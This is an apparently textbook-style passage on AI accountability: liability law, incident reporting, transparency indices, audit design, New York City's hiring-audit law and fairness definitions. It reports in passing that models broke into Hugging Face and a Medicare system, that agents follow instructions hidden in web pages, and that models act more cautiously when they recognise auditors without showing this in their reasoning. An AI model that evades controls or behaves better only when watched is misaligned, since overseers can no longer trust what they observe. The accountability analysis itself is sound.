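A person who receives a bad decision needs to know that a system was involved and to be able to reach someone with the authority to change the outcome. Robodebt's victims could appeal, but they had to disprove a debt that the government had never properly established. A fair procedure would put the burden of proof on the organisation, which holds the records.

Individual appeals correct only the cases of people who appeal. When an appeal exposes a fault in the rule or the model, the organisation should look for everyone else the fault affected, which a good log makes possible. If Robodebt's administrators had been required to do this after the first tribunal rulings, the scheme might have ended more than two years earlier.

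### Product liability from December 2026

European law is about to make it easier to get compensation for physical harm. The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules. Under both versions, a manufacturer that was not careless must still compensate people for damage from a defective product.

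The old directive left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new one expressly includes software and AI systems, whether they run on a device or over the internet, and exempts only free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If an app uses a learned component to calculate insulin doses, and an update makes it recommend too much and a patient collapses, the developer cannot avoid liability by showing that the app was safe when first sold, because the developer controlled the update. The developer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that the app needed to stay safe.

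The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, which is difficult when nobody outside the company can inspect the model. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules increase the legal risk for a developer that keeps poor logs.

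The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt, Mobley or the people who received Robodebt demands. Unless a member state removes the defence, developers can also avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Courts have not yet decided how this defence applies to learned behaviour that nobody expected.

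### Blame and the reporting of mistakes

Stronger liability may discourage people from admitting mistakes, a problem aviation addresses with confidential reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of errors and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

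The reasoning is that near misses are far more common than crashes, and only the people involved may know about them. If pilots can lose their licences for reporting a mistake, most will keep quiet. Kroll and colleagues add that investigators should generally assume that operators acted in good faith on the information they had, and that many accidents have no single root cause. In those cases, punishing one person can end the inquiry before investigators find the other causes. Aviation staff file many reports through the scheme, but its effect on safety is hard to separate from that of better aircraft and training.

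Critics reply that people who were harmed deserve more than a list of lessons learned, and that a company could use the language of blamelessness to protect its managers. Treating Robodebt as an honest mistake, for example, would have been wrong, because officials had legal advice against averaging and a series of tribunal rulings. Safety specialists partly accept this criticism and distinguish honest errors from recklessness, but in a private company the employer usually decides which is which.

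Treating individuals and organisations differently removes much of the conflict. An engineer who reports that an agent has broken into a government website should not be punished for an honest mistake, but the company should still have to tell the government quickly and explain what happened. Australia's planned penalties for companies that fail to report incidents "rapidly" fit this approach, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

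A second proposal, suggested by the government's review, could discourage prompt reporting. It would create a new crime for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. A company that promptly reported a breach might give prosecutors evidence against itself, so its lawyers could advise it to wait until it knew more. OpenAI explained its own delay as waiting until it knew more. Legislators could reduce that risk by making a prompt report count in the company's favour, as the aviation waiver does for pilots.

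## Transparency

Australian politicians could question OpenAI about the Medicare breach only because the company had reported it. Transparency is disclosure about a system and its maker to a stated audience. The definition includes the audience because how useful a document is depends on who reads it. A hospital engineer could learn a lot from a spreadsheet of test results for an X-ray tool, but most patients would learn little from it.

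Transparency is different from explaining a single output. A hospital can disclose that its tool gives a low ranking to 40 per cent of urgent portable X-rays without being able to explain why it ranked one patient's image last. Even a good explanation of that ranking would not show how often the tool is wrong.

### What to disclose, and to whom

The maker of the X-ray tool and the hospital that uses it could disclose four kinds of information:

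| Information | Example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| That AI is in use | A notice in the X-ray department | Patients, who can ask questions or complain |
| How the makers built the system | Which hospitals and machines the training images came from | Engineers, researchers and regulators |
| How well it performs | Share of urgent images in the first group, for each type of machine | Hospitals choosing a tool, and radiologists |
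| What happened after release | Urgent images that waited too long, and changes to the model | Regulators, and other hospitals with the same tool |

None of these kinds of information can replace another. Many applicants in the Workday case cannot tell whether software scored them, so accuracy figures would not help them decide whether to complain. A hospital may know exactly how the maker trained its tool but not know that the tool failed elsewhere last month.

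### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Researchers and companies have developed standard documents for much of this information:

- A datasheet describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, borrowing it from the sheets that come with electronic components. The fields cover why someone created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how others can get it, and who maintains it.
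- A model card describes a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019, with fields for the developer and version, intended uses, factors that could affect performance (such as the type of camera), performance measures, test data, training data, results for each factor, ethical considerations, and warnings.
- A system card describes a model together with the software and safeguards around it. It has no agreed set of fields. Frontier developers use the name for the reports they publish with new models, which typically cover capabilities, possible misuse and safety tests.

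A developer can fill in every field and disclose almost nothing. Here are two ways to complete part of a model card for the X-ray tool:

| Field | Empty entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Supports radiologists in their daily work | Orders the queue of adult chest X-rays; a radiologist still reads every image |
| Training data | A large and diverse set of images | 120,000 images from fixed machines at three hospitals; none from portable machines |
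| Results | High accuracy in rigorous tests | Version 2.1 put 190 of 200 urgent images from fixed machines in the first group, but only 24 of 40 from portable machines |
| Warnings | Results may vary | Put portable X-rays in the first group without using the tool |

Someone could check whether each of the useful entries is true or false. The counts also matter because a reader could not work out the uncertainty from "60 per cent" alone. With only 40 portable images, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 45 and 75 per cent.

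Real entries can give almost as little information as those in the middle column. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents for HubSpot's Breeze, a product businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot discloses that a security firm tried to break into the product, but not how the firm did this or what it found.

### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

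*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, roughly what this field also calls general-purpose models, on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. The indicators include whether a developer discloses the energy used in the final training run and how much the training data overlap with the test questions. No company adequately disclosed this overlap, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high benchmark score comes from the model having seen the questions before.

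The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects on society.

The average fell partly because the scoring criteria and the set of companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter, so that a vague statement would no longer earn a point. They also added four companies, all with low scores, which averaged about 22 compared with about 49 for the nine returning companies. Adding them lowered the 2025 average by more than eight points.

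Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a report on their own practices, and many used it to publish facts for the first time. In 2025, only 30 per cent agreed. This lowers the scores, but it is also partly a real loss of transparency, since a company that declines to answer discloses less.

Some companies clearly disclosed less in 2025. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31, and seven of the nine returning companies scored lower than before. Someone would have to score the 2025 disclosures against the old indicators to find out how much of the overall fall came from companies disclosing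 less.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, does not make a company transparent about everything else. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers can refuse to buy without answers. The index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are safer than other companies' models.

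These scores date from December 2025, before California's disclosure law took effect and before the European Union began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. They are a baseline for judging those laws and may no longer describe current practice.

### What agent developers leave out

Public information about AI agents is scarcest on safety, testing and social impact, where a mistake could do most harm. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no public information for 17 per cent of all entries, compared with 56 per cent (135 of 240) of those on safety, testing and social impact. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests. The study found no information on testing by outsiders for 23 agents, and no documented default for telling people that they were dealing with AI for 21.

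Only four agents had their own system card. The others had at most documentation for the underlying model, which can't show how the model behaves when an agent combines it with a payment card and a memory of past tasks. Developers were more willing to publish favorable results, and capability scores were available for nine agents.

Staufer and colleagues read public documents and did not test the agents, so an empty entry may mean that a developer ran a test and kept the result private. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The gaps are therefore good evidence of what a customer could find out, but weaker evidence of what developers do.

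### European disclosure duties

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required providers to design chatbots and agents so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the other duties. Providers must add marks that software can detect to generated text, images, audio and video, a rule that has covered older systems since 2 December. Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed its substance. A spell-check does not count as review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

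These duties mostly require telling people that AI is involved. Such a notice on Air Canada's chatbot would not have helped Jake Moffatt discover that its refund advice was wrong.

Providers of general-purpose models must document their models for authorities and for companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). These obligations began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers for breaking them until August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

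A hospital would most want to know the accuracy and limits of its X-ray tool. The Act will not make this information compulsory until August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) confirms.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers and addresses catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a model, they must publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and assessed catastrophic risks (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

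New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that it will require published safety frameworks from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, as does the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, whose terms appear in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025):

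| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |

OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach, so it would have missed all of these deadlines. But the deadlines apply only to reportable incidents, and the American definition of a reportable incident is narrow.

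### An incident outside the law

California's law did not require a report when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm, at minimum a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

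The Hugging Face incident arguably met the condition about testing, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and was not trying to provoke a real attack. It was less clear whether the models deceived anyone. The risk of catastrophe was even harder to show, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Mission Local reports that an official from the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

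Arnold and Llerena argue that the definition should not make deception a condition for reporting, because a regulator often needs the report to find out whether a model deceived its developer. They would require reports of loss of control and model theft even when no harm results. They also want reports to include more detail, since existing laws require little beyond the date and a short summary. A wider definition would produce more reports of minor events, but a short form takes little effort to complete, and legislators could reserve the demanding requirements for the worst cases.

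*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the basic design of SB 53. Governments may entrench bad rules if they regulate too early, but may act too late if they wait. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and letting the state verify their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

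Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and want California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, the law fell short in July, when the state learned of one of the year's most informative incidents only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Some contributors to their paper have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well, but some have a stake in it.

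Verification is also weak. A California Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standard for what companies disclose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

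OpenAI now wants California to toughen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations on 18 November that go well beyond disclosure. The recommendations, which are not yet law, would have the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown.

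### Whether disclosure improves conduct

Much of this legislation is based on the assumption that companies behave better when others can see what they do. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford disputed that assumption in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), arguing that seeing inside a system does not amount to understanding it or having power over it. A company can bury an important fact in thousands of pages, and disclosure can leave individuals to protect themselves from a system they cannot change. A company that faces neither shame nor penalties may also publish its failings without correcting them.

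Evidence from other fields gives little reason for confidence that disclosure works. In 2003, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that displaying hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent, and their study became a standard example of successful disclosure. But in 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found the same fall in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak before the grades began explained much of the apparent improvement.

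In AI, the clearest effect so far is that asking companies for disclosure can increase it. The transparency index's average score rose from 37 to 58 between its first two editions, after the researchers began asking companies for reports. The rise does not show that the companies built their models more carefully. Companies later cooperated less, which suggests that the effect may not last without a legal duty to disclose.

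Disclosure can still help others act. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a model with high cybersecurity risk without the special safeguards that OpenAI's published framework called for. This was only an accusation, but outsiders could not have made it so precisely without the framework. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, California's attorney general opened an investigation.

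These cases support the claim that disclosure helps when it includes a specific commitment or event and reaches someone with the power to respond. This claim is narrower than the one Ananny and Crawford attacked. The cases also show that, as Arnold and Llerena observe, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent, which may lead honest companies to publish less.

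### Secrets, security and gaming

Companies have reasons for withholding information, and some are good. A rival could copy a training method or buy the same data. But IBM describes its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it, so secrecy is not commercially necessary for every developer. A developer that competes on having the strongest model probably has more to lose. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding safety incidents or error rates, because that information would help customers far more than rivals.

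Security is a stronger objection. If OpenAI had described the gap in its DNS filtering before closing it, another model or an attacker might have used it. A company can usually fix a flaw before disclosing it, but nobody knows how to fix some weaknesses, such as the tendency of agents to follow instructions hidden in web pages. In such cases, a developer can warn customers about the weakness and publish how often attacks succeed, while withholding the most effective attacks.

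People may also game a system once they know how it works. If a welfare office announced that its model did not check claims below £500 for fraud, fraudsters would claim £499. But an honest applicant who sends a payslip after learning that the office rejects forms without one has done what the office wanted. The danger comes from publishing signals that are easy to fake. The office could keep its exact thresholds private and still publish what data it uses and how often it wrongly flags people.

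The usual reply to all three objections is tiered access, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. European law already does this for general-purpose models. The public gets a summary of the training content, companies that build on a model get technical documentation, and the European Commission's enforcement body, the AI Office, can demand further documents and access to the model itself (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Auditors could form another tier.

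Tiered access meets most of the objections, but it makes the public depend on officials who may lack the staff, expertise or legal power to use what they receive. Under SB 53, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that the state will share them with the legislature and the governor, possibly after removing information that companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the emergency office will also produce a report on the incidents it has been notified of. That report could cover very few incidents if a break-in like the one at Hugging Face doesn't qualify as one.

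## Audits

An audit is a systematic check of a system or organisation against stated claims or standards. A model card or an incident report is a company's own account of its system, and readers mostly have to take it on trust. An audit can give outsiders a reason to believe or doubt that account.

A useful audit has five parts: an object, a standard, access, independence and a consequence. Suppose an employer wants to know whether its software for ranking job applications treats women fairly. The audit can fail if any one part is missing:

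| Part | What it settles | How the audit fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which version the auditor checks, and in what use | The auditor tests version 3.1, but the employer uses version 3.2 with a higher pass mark |
| Standard | What result counts as a failure | Women pass at 70 per cent of the men's rate, and nobody can say whether that is acceptable |
| Access | What the auditor can see and test | The auditor sees only 500 applications that the supplier picked |
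| Independence | Who can influence the findings | The supplier can block publication, so only good results appear |
| Consequence | What follows from a failure | The auditor finds a fault, and the employer keeps using the software |

Definitions of an audit often leave out the consequences of failing one. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes a definition from the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes software standards. That definition describes an independent check of whether products or processes follow the rules that apply to them, but it includes no consequences for failure. Auditors rarely have the power to impose consequences, so these have to come from a law, a contract or a regulator.

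### Internal, contracted and independent auditors

Internal auditors work for the company but outside the team that builds the product. If the product team checks its own work, Diakopoulos suggests calling that an evaluation. Internal auditors can see almost everything and can start before launch. But their employer can ignore what they find, and the public may never hear of it.

Contracted auditors work for an outside firm paid by the company being audited. The contract determines what they can examine and publish, so the company can ask for a narrow audit and advertise the result as a general endorsement. It can also hire the firm that helped design the safeguards under review.

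Fully independent auditors, including academics, journalists and regulators, choose their own questions and need neither the company's money nor its permission. Academics and journalists usually see only a product's outputs, and only after its release, when it may already have harmed people. Regulators may have legal powers to demand more access.

### The internal audit method of Raji and colleagues

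Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, describe an internal audit with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with two invented products, a tool that screens reports of child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

During scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could affect. The product team gives them the product's requirements and the ethical principles the team has promised to follow. The auditors look at similar products elsewhere, then write an ethical review and an assessment of likely social effects. Raji and colleagues want outside experts and people from marginalised groups to take part, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

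During mapping, the auditors identify who built each part and how the parts fit together. They interview staff and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways a product could fail and the effects of each failure. For example, the photo booth might not work for autistic people, or for people whose culture expects a serious face in photographs. A false alarm from the screening tool could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death.

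The auditors then collect the documents the team should already have, including datasheets and model cards. If some are missing, the auditors may be able to make the team write them. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that about 78 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, which is a reason to test the booth on older customers.

In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the product fail in the ways they have listed. For instance, they could vary details linked to race or income in the profiles they give the screening tool and see whether its predictions change. They rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is.

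In the reflection stage, the company decides what to do. The auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo booth could go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on. The company might delay or cancel the screening tool. The auditors put the documents from every stage into a file, like the design history file of a medical device, and write a summary report.

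The method is thorough about what is audited and what auditors can access, but weaker on the other parts of an audit. Auditors judge a product against the company's own principles, and Raji and colleagues don't specify how close the error rates for different groups must be. They accept that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and point out that industries where internal audits work well, such as aviation, also have outside regulators. Both of the paper's example products are invented, so it is not evidence that the method prevents harm.

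### What each level of access can support

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs, and can retrain it. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding material, such as code, training data and the developer's own test results.

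Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, would add staff to the list. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. Each kind of access can support different claims:

| Access | Example of a claim it can support |
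|---|---|
| Outputs | On these test images, the product makes more errors for women than for men |
| Model internals | A short period of retraining removes the model's refusal to help with cyberattacks |
| Documents and data | The developer trained the X-ray tool without any images from portable machines |
| Staff | Engineers reported the fault before the launch, and a manager overruled them |

Output tests, like other tests, are weak evidence that a fault is absent. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor who sees a chatbot refuse a dangerous request can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because the thief could run it without the filter.

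*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends output access as the minimum for any audit because it works for any type of model and provides direct evidence of how the particular system behaves. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument. Even an auditor who has read all the documents must run the system to say how it behaves, but running it alone supports few claims about why it behaves that way or what it might do after retraining.

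Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying it. Auditors could also work in secure rooms or under legal duties of confidentiality. Their report should state what access they had so that readers can judge how much a good result means.

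### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (2018), one of the best-known audits in AI, required access only to the outputs of the systems it tested. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products misclassified less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men but more than 20 per cent of darker-skinned women.

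Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not named. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the first audit | 2017 test | 2018 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
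| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by half to more than nine-tenths. Amazon, which that audit had not named, had about the same error rate on darker-skinned women in 2018 as IBM and Face++ had a year earlier. This is good evidence that naming companies made them act, although the audit had no legal force.

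A weakness of the comparison is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so the named companies could have tuned their products to this kind of picture. A lower error rate also does not settle whether anyone should use software to guess people's gender.

This audit was unusually likely to succeed because anyone could buy access to the products and test them, the results were easy to understand, and the companies could fix much of the problem with better training data. Few of these conditions hold for hiring software, which outsiders usually can't test without applying for jobs.

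### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it gives them above-average scores. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

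A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. Each student searched as a keen applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their procedures. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues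 use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no audit and can't tell whether the employer needed one.

Employers also had good reasons not to publish their audits. A poor result could help an applicant sue for discrimination, and the law did not protect employers from such lawsuits. Fines for a single violation could reach $547,500 a year, but a lawsuit could cost much more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants who did not know that a tool had scored them had no reason to complain.

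Publication does not guarantee a meaningful audit either. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The law allows auditors to use test data when they lack enough real data, and some audits used randomly generated applicant scores. Auditors can also pool data from many employers, so an employer might publish an audit with almost no data on its own hiring.

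In 83 per cent of the audits, auditors left some applicants out of the comparison because their sex or race was unknown. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, the women's rate is 80 per cent of the men's. Under a common American rule of thumb, a figure below 80 per cent suggests discrimination. If the tool also rejected 50 people of unknown sex and all of them were women, only 40 of 150 women passed, and their rate falls to 53 per cent of the men's. This extreme case is unlikely, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that a passing result can mean little when many people are left out.

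Some employers and suppliers publish unfavourable figures. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group's rate was less than 80 per cent of the comparison group's. But the law sets no pass mark, and JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that city guidance does not require employers to act on the results. An employer can publish evidence of a large disparity, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, though it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

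### What the comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the law's first two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the right department.

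The city agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to direct complaints properly, train staff, write procedures for handling cases and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools.

The department responsible also has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher investigations and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

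Better enforcement should catch employers that plainly fall under the law and ignore it. It will do less about employers that have arranged their procedures to stay outside the law, and it can't set a pass mark for audits. Legislators would have to change the law to fix those problems. Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to submit every audit to a public archive, so that nobody can quietly replace an old result.

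### The White House Accord and Illinois's SB 315

The audits that governments and companies now plan for frontier developers have some of the same gaps. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that includes outside audits. In early December they agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

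| By | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a staff team that watches over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum in-house standards for those controls into force, and try to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping its promises |

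The companies must hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Singer and colleagues count Illinois among the states that California's SB 53 inspired, but the Illinois law goes further by making audits compulsory. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do this. Until 2028, the main American commitments to outside audits of frontier developers are voluntary.

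### Who sets the standard and who pays

The accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods and disclosure of business ties between auditor and client. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably gain customers from these rules. Her criticism is still sound, because a company that can choose any auditor and any scope can make its audit very easy to pass.

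Several groups could write the missing standards. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release, like the one through which American brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company. An industry body would have the technical knowledge, but its members would write their own rules. A law could also require companies to fix the problems auditors find, which Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology considers essential for evaluations to change what companies do.

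Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are paid matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. But the accord's published deadlines include nothing like these protections.

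In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed instead that evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the freedom to publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo similarly expects that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

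Anthropic would keep the right to remove confidential material from reports, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Someone outside the company would need to check the removals, because otherwise outsiders could not tell whether it had kept that promise.

### Whether methods can keep pace

Even a well-paid and independent auditor of a frontier model would lack an agreed method. In August 2026, the research group Transluce reported that models behave differently on the same tasks when only the user's apparent identity changes. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer users who appeared to be from AI companies more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. An auditor who is recognisable as one may therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

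Chiodo recommends observing models when they do not detect that they are being checked. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that reviewing a random sample of real conversations would not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both kinds of evidence, along with access to the model's internals.

Annual audits also work poorly for models that developers replace every few months, because a report may describe a version that customers no longer use. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes retesting every three months, which should reduce this problem but will cost more. It also needs more auditors, who are already hard to find. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and many of the people with those skills work for the companies that need auditing.

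## Fairness

Even an auditor with full access and independence can't judge whether a system is fair until someone defines what result counts as fair. New York City's hiring law contains no such definition. Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness that an auditor could calculate, but some conflict, so a system that passes one test may be bound to fail another.

### Four definitions

For a system that either flags a person or doesn't, let Ŷ = 1 if it flags the person, Y = 1 if the person has the property it is meant to detect, and A be the person's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is then the share of group a that the system flags.

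Equal selection rates, also known as statistical parity, require the same share in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

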